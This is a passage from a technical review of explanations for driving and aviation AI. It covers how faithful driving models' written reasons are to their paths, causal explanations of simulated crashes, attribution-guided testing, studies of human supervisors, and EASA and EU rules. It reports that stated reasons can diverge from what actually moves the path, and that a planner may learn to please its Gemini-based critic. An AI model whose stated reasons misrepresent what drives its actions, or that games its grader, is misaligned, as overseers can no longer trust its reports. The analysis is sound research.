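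A clear view of a green light could therefore have outweighed the false reasons in Chembu and colleagues' scene. But that doesn't explain why the paths stayed close together when the cameras and motion history were hidden and the model had little left but the reason. The planner may fall back on a default path when most of its inputs are missing, or the new words may never have reached it. Alpamayo's planner reads stored features rather than the words, so a tester has to recompute those features after changing the text. Nguyen and colleagues did this, and the path changed. Repeating their braking test with the software that produced the null result would help settle the question.

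The rest of Chembu and colleagues' benchmark provides weaker evidence about whether the text determines the car's path. Across 13 models, accuracy on questions about causes in a scene had almost no correlation with the accuracy of planned paths. But this compares different models, and a model could answer questions poorly and still follow its own reasons closely. The team also asked models to plan as if something in the scene were different. Many plans hardly changed, but it may be sensible for a driving system to ignore a prompt that supposes a red light when its cameras show a green one.

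A model's driving can also depend on the text of a reason without depending on its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found that giving ORION a reason from a moment when it had braked shortened its planned path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet of the three models they tested, ORION's stated intentions agreed best overall with its changes in speed, so comparing only a model's words with its driving would have been a misleading way to choose which model to trust.

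### Does writing a reason improve the driving?

Developers often justify having a model write reasons by pointing to better driving. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) of Nvidia ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios with and without its written reason. With the reason, the planned path was on average 11.8% closer to the one the human driver took.

To suppress the reason, they limited the model to one token of text instead of 512. They acknowledge that this changes the amount of text as well as its content, and suggest meaningless text of equal length as a further control. The editing study included something close to that control. For Alpamayo-R1, deleting the reason moved the path 0.22 metres more than paraphrasing it did, but replacing it with filler of the same length moved the path only 0.03 metres more than paraphrasing. This suggests that much of the benefit could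 come from having text in that position, regardless of its content. However, the filler experiment measured how far the path moved, not whether it became more accurate.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also degraded the camera images with noise, fog, darkness or glare. The path changed 5.3 times as much when the stated reason changed as when it stayed the same. Their measure combines all 64 points of the path, so the reported values of 21.8 and 4.1 metres correspond to typical gaps of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. This link could make a changed reason a useful warning sign, but it is weak evidence that the reason moved the path, because degrading the images can disturb both.

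Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, varied how strongly the reason pulls on Alpamayo-1.5's path. At each step from noise to trajectory, their method computes the planner's next move twice, as v₁ with the reason and v₀ without it, and uses

v = v₀ + w (v₁ − v₀)

A weight w of 0 removes the reason, 1 gives the original model, and values above 1 exaggerate the reason's effect. The researchers also trained small networks to choose w at every step. The second column below shows how planned paths scored against recorded drives, and the last two show results from 300 simulated drives in which the model's plans controlled the car.

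| Weight of the reason | Path error score | Drives passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 1.13 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 (original) | 1.17 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 0.98 | 262 | 7 |

Removing the reason slightly improved the match with recorded drives but led to more collisions when the model drove. A test on recordings alone would therefore have suggested that the reason was slightly harmful. However, the difference between 243 and 252 passes is about what chance would typically produce with one run per scene, treating the runs as independent. The evidence that reasons help Alpamayo-1.5 drive safely is suggestive at best, and the half-strength results give no sign that following the reason fully is better than following it partly.

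Even a large improvement would not show that the text is faithful. Writing text gives the network extra computation, which can help whether or not the words describe what it relies on. The text can also help while leaving out part of what the model relies on. A model that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" may brake more reliably because of that sentence while also relying on the brake lights of the car ahead without mentioning them.

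### Training the reason and the path to agree

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, separate faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance whether or not it is faithful. They then distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness concerns cause and effect inside the model and requires the path to depend on the image only through the text. For a reason z consisting of a single step, this means

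p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where a is the path, o the image and do(z = z′) means that someone overwrites the reason with z′. If the new text says "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the image shows.

Behavioural faithfulness can be tested without intervention, by checking whether the parts of an output fit together. The paper's own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision, and then plans a path. The test covers five links: image to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to path, and justification to path. An output passes only if all five are consistent.

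The mechanistic definition is too strict for a driving system. A sentence about a pedestrian doesn't give the pedestrian's position to the nearest 20 centimetres, so a planner that used only the text would drive badly. It also couldn't override a false reason, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 did so when a stopped car blocked its lane. A more practical requirement is that changing the reason should change the path in the stated direction when the images allow more than one path.

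Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can pass the five checks without being mechanistically faithful, because it can compute its path separately and write reasons that match. They also prove that every mechanistically faithful model passes the checks, assuming that each step is a sensible response to the one before. Without that assumption, a faithful model can fail. For example, a model that writes "the road is clear" for every image and accelerates because of that sentence fails the first check whenever the road is blocked, even though its path depends on the image only through the text. The two claims at the start of this section therefore need separate tests.

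To train for consistency, they built a critic called Pinocchio. They had Google's Gemini label the links in 40,000 outputs, many with deliberate errors, and trained a smaller model to predict those labels. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link. During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward was

reward = −(path error) + Σ log c + format reward

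where c is the critic's estimated probability that a link is consistent, and the sum runs over the five links. The table shows results on about 20,000 German driving scenes, after training on American ones.

| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent | Path matches justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 6.12 m | 28% | 43% |
| Plus reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43% | 59% |
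| Plus reward for matching expert reasons | 4.28 m | 58% | 65% |
| Plus reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61% | 71% |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, Pinocchio raised consistency but increased path error by about 4%. The consistency gain over rewarding agreement with expert reasons was small. Gemini also judged the final outputs, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to produce what Gemini rates as consistent.

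The team also tested whether consistency helps in rare situations by adding hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to 66 scenes. They report that their planner responded appropriately, in both words and path, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, or about five scenes against three. The difference was clearer for paths alone, at 32% against 15%. The test did not include closed-loop driving.

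Nvidia used a related reward for agreement between reason and action in the last stage of training Alpamayo-1.5. In the editing study, swapping or negating the decision had about six times as much effect on Alpamayo-1.5 as on Alpamayo-R1, as one would expect if such a reward makes the path depend more on the text. The reward may not be the only cause of this difference. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in that last stage, whereas Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

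Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement harms the model's causal reasoning by tying its text to familiar driving patterns. Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 37% of their questions about causes correctly, compared with 71% for the general model they treat as its starting point. However, they base this explanation on three models with different training. Alpamayo-1.5 also scored below the 46% expected from guessing, and they counted answers their software couldn't read as wrong, so formatting may explain part of the gap.

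Tying the path more closely to the stated reasons is also risky if the reasons are unreliable, because a mistaken reason can then override what the cameras show, as happened with the pedestrian near the kerb. A developer who rewards agreement between reason and path therefore also has to check the reasons against the scene. Pinocchio's first link does this, but it was among the hardest for the critic to judge, with a balanced accuracy of 81%, and the trained planner's descriptions matched the image in only 69% of the German scenes.

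## Which explanations help to reproduce a failure, and which to prevent it?

The editing experiments in the last section erased objects from a model's camera images and compared the planned paths. After a crash in a simulator, an engineer can remove an object from the scene itself and rerun the whole drive. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech et al., 2026) points out that such reruns can show which objects are enough to reproduce the crash and which changes would prevent it. These are separate questions, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for the other.

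The example is a simulated car on a track with round obstacles. A neural network steers the car using images from a lidar scanner, which measures distances with laser light. Each run gets the code 1 if the car reaches the end of the track and −i if it crashes at or near obstacle i.

### Enough to cause the crash, or enough to prevent it

Let r(S) be the code for a run with only the obstacles in S on the track, and let N be all the obstacles in the original scene. S is a sufficient explanation if

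r(S) = r(N)

and no smaller set within S reproduces the crash. T is a necessary explanation if

r(N without T) ≠ r(N)

and no smaller set within T changes the outcome. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, had already applied sufficient explanations to driving, and the newer paper adds necessary ones. Both resemble delta debugging, a software technique that reruns a program on parts of its input until every remaining part is relevant to the failure, as *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes.

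In the example, the car hits obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Suppose an engineer learns that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to cause the crash, and treats them as a list of things to fix. The engineer moves obstacle 3, because it is the easiest to move, and considers the problem solved. The car still hits obstacle 6, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Obstacles 1 and 3 are redundant, like the two pixels of the obstacle detector. Removing all three listed obstacles would prevent this crash, but only because obstacle 6 would be gone, and obstacle 6 may be something that can't be removed, such as a bridge pillar.

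The opposite mistake is to use the necessary explanation as a test case. With only obstacles 1 and 3 on the track, the original crash does not happen, so a team could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the controller.

Both sufficient sets contain obstacle 5, so removing it seems an obvious repair, but Yaacov and colleagues do not report whether it works. If the car still hit obstacle 6 after the removal, there would have to be another sufficient set without obstacle 5. An engineer who knows only some of the sufficient sets therefore cannot work out which repairs will succeed.

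Even knowing every sufficient explanation of a failure may not be enough to find every way to prevent it. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a crash whose only sufficient explanation is obstacles 7, 8 and 9. Yet removing obstacle 0 alone prevents the crash, presumably because the remaining obstacles, including 7, 8 and 9, lead the car along a different path.

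A set of obstacles counts as sufficient here if the crash still happens when all the other obstacles are absent. This is a weaker condition than a verifier's for pixels, which requires the prediction to stay the same for every permitted value of the other pixels. Yaacov and colleagues suggest producing more examples of a rare crash by keeping the sufficient set and varying everything else. Because the condition is weaker, some of the new scenes may not produce a crash, so the engineer has to run each one. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a tool for generating such variations, sorts the results into runs without a failure, runs with a different failure, and runs that fail for the original reason.

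### Searching for a necessary explanation

With 19 obstacles, one of which has to stay, there are 18 ways to remove one obstacle, 153 to remove two and 816 to remove three. To avoid trying them all, Yaacov and colleagues estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1/k if the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle has k members, and 0 if no necessary explanation contains it. In the example, obstacles 1 and 3 each have responsibility 1/2, and obstacle 6 has responsibility 1.

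The algorithm works as follows:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles and run the simulation each time. Yaacov and colleagues used 50 groups.
2. Keep the groups whose removal changed the outcome, except those that contain a smaller group that also did.
3. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
4. Starting with the highest score, remove one obstacle after another until the outcome changes.
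5. Test smaller sets within the removed obstacles to find a minimal one.

The algorithm considers only obstacles that the car observed before the crash, since the car could not have reacted to the others. Poor estimates require extra runs but do not make the answer wrong, because the simulator confirms each set. The guarantee assumes that removing every movable obstacle would change the outcome.

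Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 tracks in LiteRacer, a simple simulator, and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed one. Each track had 100 crash scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles. They barred the algorithm from removing the obstacle the car had hit, since that answer is trivial. For scenes with 19 obstacles, they reported that in LiteRacer it needed 25% to 62% fewer runs than an exhaustive search, but in MetaDrive only 5% to 14% fewer. The guided search still averaged 2,305 runs on the hardest track.

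The reported savings are probably too high, because the average run counts seem to leave out the 50 random removals. One average is only 52 runs, which would leave two for the search itself if the removals were included. With 50 runs added to each average, the guided search would need more runs than the exhaustive one in two of the 15 MetaDrive settings. That would also explain why the researchers say the guidance did not always save more runs there than it used, although their table shows savings in every setting.

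Counting obstacles also gives a coarse ranking. In the crash involving obstacles 7, 8 and 9, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents it, so all five have a responsibility of 1. The companion paper therefore replaces the count with 1/(1 + d), where d is the smallest total distance by which obstacles must move to change the outcome. Obstacle 8 then scores 0.90 (a distance of about 0.11) and obstacle 0 scores 0.36 (about 1.8). This score is more useful for repairs, since moving obstacle 8 slightly would have prevented the crash.

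### From an explanation to a safer scene

Yaacov and colleagues look for a counterfactual, which here means a similar scene without the failure. They use a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compare this approach with random search and with DeCaF, a method from *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026). DeCaF learns from earlier runs which inputs tend to pass, then looks for a passing input close to the one that failed.

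In LiteRacer, both random search and the new method always succeeded, so those scenes are too easy to show a difference between the two methods. The table gives the number of successes in MetaDrive, out of 100 scenes per track, with 100 simulation runs per scene.

| Track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87 | 59 | 74 |
| Straight | 74 | 27 | 38 |
| Mixed | 80 | 54 | 60 |

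Doubling the number of runs raised random search's successes on the straight track from 38 to only 44, so knowing which obstacles to move helped more than doubling the runs. With 400 runs, the new method also made the smallest changes in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, counting only scenes where all three methods succeeded. For scenes with 19 obstacles, it took 7 to 19 minutes on average, depending on the track, compared with 8 to 25 for DeCaF.

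The comparison with DeCaF is less informative than the one with random search. Ghazal and colleagues designed DeCaF for signals that vary over time, such as throttle and brake, and its best version corrected 82% of failures in their own tests. Their transmission example has ten adjustable numbers. With 18 movable obstacles there are 36 coordinates, which is a lot to learn from 100 runs.

### When a changed outcome is not a repair

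The algorithm stops when the outcome code changes, even if it changes from −6 to −2 because the car hit something else. Elimelech and colleagues show a scene in which removing one obstacle moves the crash to another part of the track. They had a good reason to distinguish between crashes, because otherwise an explanation of one could describe another. To prevent failures, however, the engineer needs a code of 1. Yaacov and colleagues describe their goal as a scene in which the system passes, but they define success as avoiding the original failure, so the successes in the table may include other crashes. Accepting only runs with a code of 1 would exclude any such crashes.

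The method also assumes that the same scene always gives the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a wheeled robot for which identical simulator inputs can lead to different outcomes, partly because of computing and communication delays. According to a study cited in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), about a third of the driving scenarios tested in the CARLA simulator may be unreliable in this way.

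Even rare variation between runs can produce a false explanation when a search makes many attempts. Suppose a crash fails to recur by chance in 1% of runs, and removing any one or two obstacles would not prevent it. A search that tries the 171 such removals in turn and stops at the first changed outcome has an 82% chance of returning a false explanation. Repeating the run for each removal that seems to prevent the crash would catch most of these errors. Repetition would not help with failures that depend on the simulator, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that a second simulator sometimes cannot reproduce failures found in the first.

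Finally, the causes are objects in the scene, not pixels in the sensor image. Removing an obstacle changes both what the network receives and what the car can hit, so the result doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the obstacle or detected it and steered badly. An engineer could separate these effects by hiding the obstacle from the simulated scanner while leaving it on the track.

### Using attribution maps to choose tests

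All of these methods start from a known crash, but attribution maps can help find new ones. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested a small rover that follows a track marked with tape. Its network turns each camera image into a speed and a turning command. They looked for noise patterns that would drive the rover off the track when added to every image.

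They picked 51 varied images from a set of 16,048, computed an Integrated Gradients map for each and added up the absolute scores:

Hᵢ = Σₓ |aᵢ(x)|  and  Wᵢ = Hᵢ / Σⱼ Hⱼ

Here aᵢ(x) is the attribution of pixel i in image x, and Wᵢ is the probability of placing noise at that pixel. A search program then added, moved, resized and removed up to ten small discs of noise, using W to choose new positions. It kept the patterns that changed the turning command most relative to the number of pixels they covered. After 1,000 steps, Sohail and colleagues ran the remaining patterns in a simulator.

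| Search | Patterns that drove the rover off the track (median) | Search time (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 53.85% | 63 min |
| One image at a time, no map | 50.0% | 49 min |
| All 51 images, no map | 57.5% | 76 min |
| All 51 images, with map | 70.0% | 99 min |

The unguided search lacks the map, but it also doesn't build on the best patterns found so far, as the full method does. Comparing the last two rows isolates the map's contribution, which is 12.5 percentage points. This difference was statistically significant, but the search with the map took 30% longer, and Sohail and colleagues did not compare the two at equal running time.

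The gain also doesn't show that the maps were faithful. The sum over 51 images probably highlights the part of the image where the tape usually appears. A search that favoured the lower half of the image might have done as well, but the experiment did not include that control.

*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used attribution maps to make simulated roads harder for DAVE-2, the steering network that ThirdEye monitored. It bent each road where the map changed most from frame to frame. After ten changes per road, between 58% and 87% of the 55 roads had caused a failure, depending on the settings and on which of three attribution methods was used, compared with 51% for random changes. The maps therefore helped to choose where to bend the road, but they added little to the choice of direction, since bending it towards the side of the image with the higher attribution worked no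 better overall than bending it the other way or choosing the direction at random.

### Why an imperfect map is good enough here

Unlike a runtime monitor, a test generator uses the map only to choose where to search, then runs the system to check whether it fails. Suppose the network is vulnerable to noise in a region that covers 1% of the image. A random search places one in 100 discs of noise there. A map that gives the region 10% of the weight raises this to one in ten, and a map that gives it 0.1% lowers it to one in 1,000. The second map slows the search, but it cannot cause a safe run to be counted as a failure.

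A map can still keep the search away from a weakness altogether. Sohail and colleagues use a black baseline, so a pixel that is black in all 51 images gets a weight of zero, and the program never chooses it as the position for a new disc. Mixing in some random choices would prevent this:

W′ᵢ = (1 − λ) Wᵢ + λ/n

where n is the number of pixels and λ the share of random choices. With λ = 0.2, the vulnerable region receives at least one disc in 500 on average, however bad the map is.

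This tolerance applies only to the failures the search finds. If the search finds none, the engineer still doesn't know whether the system is safe or the map highlighted the wrong places. The 70% success rate also doesn't estimate how often the rover would fail in use, because the search selects for harmful patterns.

The result also depends on the system used for the check. Sohail and colleagues tried 60 of the patterns on the real rover and compared each result with two simulator runs. When the simulator predicted a failure, the real rover failed in 58 of 61 comparisons. Some of this agreement is expected, because 43 of the 60 patterns made the real rover fail. When the simulator predicted no failure, the real rover still left the track in 28 of 59 comparisons. The real track had tighter turns, which may explain some of these misses.

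## What should operators and certifiers conclude from an explanation?

A test engineer misled by a saliency map loses only some simulator time, but a safety driver, remote operator or pilot who acts on a misleading map cannot repeat the run. An explanation helps these people only if it leads them to accept more of the model's correct outputs or reject more of its wrong ones.

A supervisor's trust in a system is a poor measure of whether explanations help. Suppose a supervisor sees 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Without explanations, the supervisor accepts 95% of the correct outputs and catches half of the wrong ones. With explanations, the supervisor trusts the system more, accepts 99% of the correct outputs and catches only a fifth of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise from 941 to 974, but missed errors also rise, from 10 to 16. A study therefore has to report separately how often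 supervisors accept correct outputs and how often they catch wrong ones.

### What the studies of people measured

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a simulated driving study with 232 participants. Some of the car's explanations contained errors, but its driving stayed the same. The errors lowered all four ratings: comfort with relying on the car, preference for relying on it over taking control, satisfaction with the explanation, and confidence in the car's driving ability. The strength of the effect depended on how harmful and difficult the situation seemed.

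These ratings measure trust, not whether people would take over at the right moment. The drop in confidence might be sensible on a real road. If a car misnames an object because its perception model misread the image, the planner may have used the same misreading. But if the car's explanation is only loosely connected to its path, as in some of the driving models described earlier, a wrong explanation could lead a driver to take over from a car that was driving well.

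The evidence on whether explanations help people understand the model better comes from slower tasks. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability*, participants studied five example images in each of three sessions, then predicted an image classifier's decisions in a short test after each session. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, computed without using the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation. The maps presumably looked reasonable, since conspicuous objects are often what a classifier is meant to recognise.

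Participants in the dog-classifier study by Adebayo and colleagues, described earlier, also worked without time pressure. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) came closer to a physical setting by showing explanations in augmented reality. Six people inspected object detectors, one of which had to find a television remote on a cluttered desk. Six people are enough to help improve an interface, but too few to estimate how often explanations reveal errors.

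A driver has much less time. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), every automated trial in a driving simulator included a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle from the side, and participants had to notice and intervene. The experimenters had warned them that the system might detect objects falsely and cause collisions, so they were probably more alert than someone whose car had worked reliably for months. The experiment examined how drivers keep control when automation fails and did not test whether an explanation helps them.

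None of these studies shows that explanations help a driver catch a perception error in time, and the distances involved make it doubtful. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 40 metres while the driver looks at a map for two seconds, whereas the car in the earlier braking example needed 25 metres to stop. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) concerns interfaces that make drivers more aware of what is about to happen. That may be a more practical aim, because a driver who sees that the car is about to steer into a motorcycle doesn't need to know which pixels caused it.

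Explanations are more useful to an operator before a trip than during it. Once engineers know that the aircraft's shadow disturbs a network used for taxiing, an instructor can teach pilots to expect the problem. A pilot who first sees a heat map of the shadow when the aircraft is already drifting has to interpret the map and judge whether it is right while steering.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

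The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, set out its expectations in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance for companies seeking approval, not binding law. It separates explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators from explanations for the people who use the system in operation. The need for the latter depends on how much authority the system has:

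| Level | Example from the guidance | Explanation for the user in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Improved visual detection of other aircraft | Nothing beyond existing display rules |
| 1B, assistance | Suggesting an airport for a diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
| 2A, cooperation | Configuring the aircraft for an approach | Enough for the user to work with the system |
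| 2B, collaboration | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a shared goal |
| 3A, more autonomous | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B, fully autonomous | Flight with no human user | None, because there is no user |

A camera that only points out traffic to a pilot therefore needs no additional explanation. TaxiNet would probably need one if it steered an airliner under a pilot's supervision, because it would be acting automatically.

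EASA lists five attributes for explanations to users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Relevance means that the user can judge from the explanation whether the decision was appropriate. Validity comes closest to faithfulness. Under Objective EXP-17, the applicant has to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests means of compliance for EXP-11 to EXP-16 but not for EXP-17, so it doesn't tell applicants which test would show that an explanation is valid.

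EASA also sees no need or benefit in explaining a decision in real time after the system has made it if the situation is time-critical. A separate objective requires the system to inform users about unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act. This division is reasonable because a pilot can respond to "position estimate unreliable" without seeing a saliency map.

The guidance is less convincing where it suggests that users who trust the system might accept less detailed explanations, while those with low trust might want more information to build it. Users who trust the system too much would then get the least help noticing its errors. It would be safer to base the level of detail on how often the system fails in the current conditions.

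For engineers and authorities, explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, reveal remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. The applicant must identify and document suitable methods, and EASA gives saliency maps as an example. EASA expects this at every level, with the rigour depending mainly on how critical the system is. The objective sets no minimum score for faithfulness and no limit on how much a map may change.

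The guidance requires the model to be stable, but not its explanations. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises the evidence EASA wants as measurable limits on generalisation error, verification against a formal specification, and stable, robust behaviour throughout the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed for). A classifier could meet the stability requirement even if its attribution maps changed completely from one frame to the next.

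A table on reusing approved models has another gap. The objective on explanation methods applies again if an applicant moves a function to a different airport, but EASA expects no change if only the computing platform changes. An applicant who also changes how the system stores brightness values when switching platforms should recompute a sample of explanation maps, because the maps can change as they did for the shifted digits.

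Investigators may benefit most from the requirement that the applicant provide the means to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. Separate objectives cover version control and reproducibility. With the original frames and the exact network, an investigator can erase a shadow, rerun the model and measure the effect, which is not possible with only a stored heat map.

The binding rules are still in progress. EASA published the proposal NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) called for a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context". It also warned that having a human in the loop is not enough, and suggested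 that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. The first proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and rules out learning during operation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) also reports a move towards domain-specific requirements. The industry standard ED-324 was still in development in June 2026, with a target of December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

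### Road vehicles and the EU AI Act

Road-vehicle standards approach this question through the manufacturer's safety argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, which covers the evaluation of autonomous products, both rely on a structured argument supported by evidence, often called a safety case. An explanation can support a particular claim in that argument, so its main reader is the certifier rather than the driver.

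Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) show why a manufacturer might want an explanation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* lists 14 safety concerns, including the incomprehensibility of neural networks. A safety engineer has to identify the sources of errors and argue that the manufacturer has dealt with them. If nobody understands the network, most of the evaluation consists of statistical tests of a black box.

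Abrecht and colleagues point out that different causes of the same error need different remedies. A detector might miss a pedestrian because of poor labels, an unfamiliar type of clothing or dependence on the background. More photographs of the clothing would not fix a dependence on the background. An explanation is useful if it helps the engineer distinguish between these causes.

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it can interpret the output correctly and override it. Neither article prescribes an attribution map or a test of faithfulness. Article 15 requires the system to be accurate and robust, but does not extend this requirement to its explanations.

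These duties mostly apply to cars and aircraft indirectly. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write rules under the EU's main aviation regulation, and Articles 107 and 109 require the same for motor vehicles. NPA 2025-07 is part of that process, and EASA describes it as a response to those requirements.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council approved the amendment in June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it took effect on 27 July, and the duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither date is a deadline for explaining the outputs of a car or an airliner, because that depends on the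 sector rules.

Technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which is not specific to vehicles, describes ways to meet the explainability needs of different groups.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A detector trained mostly on pedestrians at zebra crossings may have learned to treat the stripes as evidence of a person. Under ISO 21448, that dependence is a functional insufficiency. A pedestrian who crosses elsewhere is the triggering condition, the missed detection is the output insufficiency, and the failure to brake is the hazardous behaviour.

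Attribution maps can suggest this fault, but a claim about the detector needs a test of the detector. The manufacturer could build this part of the safety case as follows, with invented figures:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Removing the stripes makes the detector miss a pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches |
| Reason for concern | In the training images, most pedestrians are on crossings |
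| Explanation | On average, the stripes receive 2% of the attribution for "pedestrian" |
| Test | 3,000 different simulated approaches, each run with and without stripes |
| Result | No pedestrian detected with stripes is missed without them |
| Remaining doubt | Other cues, unrealistic images, scenes missing from the test |

A "miss" here means that the detector fails to report the pedestrian before the car reaches the last point at which it can still stop. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misses in 3,000 approaches would be

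0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the test supports the claim with 95% confidence, provided the approaches are independent and resemble those on the road. Three thousand frames from a few drives would not be enough.

Even then, the claim is modest, because a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 misses a day if 1,000 cars each met 20 pedestrians a day away from crossings. Supporting a limit of 1 in a million in the same way would take about three million approaches without a miss.

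The explanation contributes little to this result, because the test would support the claim just as well if the manufacturer deleted the row from the table. The map is more informative when it conflicts with the test. If the stripes receive 2% of the attribution but removing them causes many misses, the map has omitted a cause, and the manufacturer should stop using that method to look for such cues. If the stripes receive 30% but removing them causes no misses, the pedestrian's own shape may have been enough for detection in every scene. The engineer should then repeat the test at dusk or with the pedestrian partly hidden, where the detector may need the stripes.

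The manufacturer also has to show that the 2% holds beyond one set of images. If slight sensor noise raises it to 30% while the detection stays the same, the manufacturer can't use the figure as evidence.

In this example, the main claim is about missed pedestrians, and the explanation supports one step in the argument for it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from a British project that trains AI agents to manage air traffic, instead makes explainability the goal of the assurance case. That suits a system whose controllers need to understand its advice. For a detector that triggers the brakes, an assurance case that proved only that the maps were clear would not address the risk of missing a pedestrian.

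### Should an explanation count as safety evidence?

*Explainable AI* (2026) argues that models should be explained as well as tested, just as structural inspection examines how a thing is built as well as how it has performed so far. Attribution maps could reveal whether a model relies on physically meaningful features, and experts could check explanations against known physical laws. This would give regulators an audit trail. The paper also raises the objection that a model that never failed wouldn't need to be understood in this way. But all perception models can fail, and tests can't cover every image, so there is a serious case for examining how the models work.

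The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group quoted by Halldale, considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use in aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Adding heat maps would not make such a system understandable, because some maps hardly depend on the network's weights.

The comparison with structural inspection also weakens the proposal. Engineers trust an ultrasonic crack detector because they have tried it on parts with known cracks and measured how often it finds them. Similar tests of attribution maps, using planted cues, gave poor or mixed results, particularly when the tester didn't know what to look for.

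A measured detection rate would show how much a map is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pedestrian detector relies on the stripes. The manufacturer trains many similar networks, some with this fault and some without, and finds that the maps flag the stripes in 60% of the faulty networks and 20% of the sound ones. If the map for the real detector doesn't flag them, the chance of a fault falls to

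(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5%

If it does flag them, the chance rises to 25%. If the maps flag 60% of both groups, the chance stays at 10% whatever they show. Without these rates, a certifier can't tell which case applies.

The practical disagreement is over whether a map may replace a test. Suppose engineers have 20 cues to examine, such as stripes, kerbs and shadows, and each needs 3,000 paired approaches. If the network relies on one cue and the maps rank it in their top three, the engineers will find it within 9,000 pairs by testing the highest-ranked cues first. Ruling out all 20 still takes 60,000 pairs, unless the certifier accepts a low map score as a reason not to test a cue.

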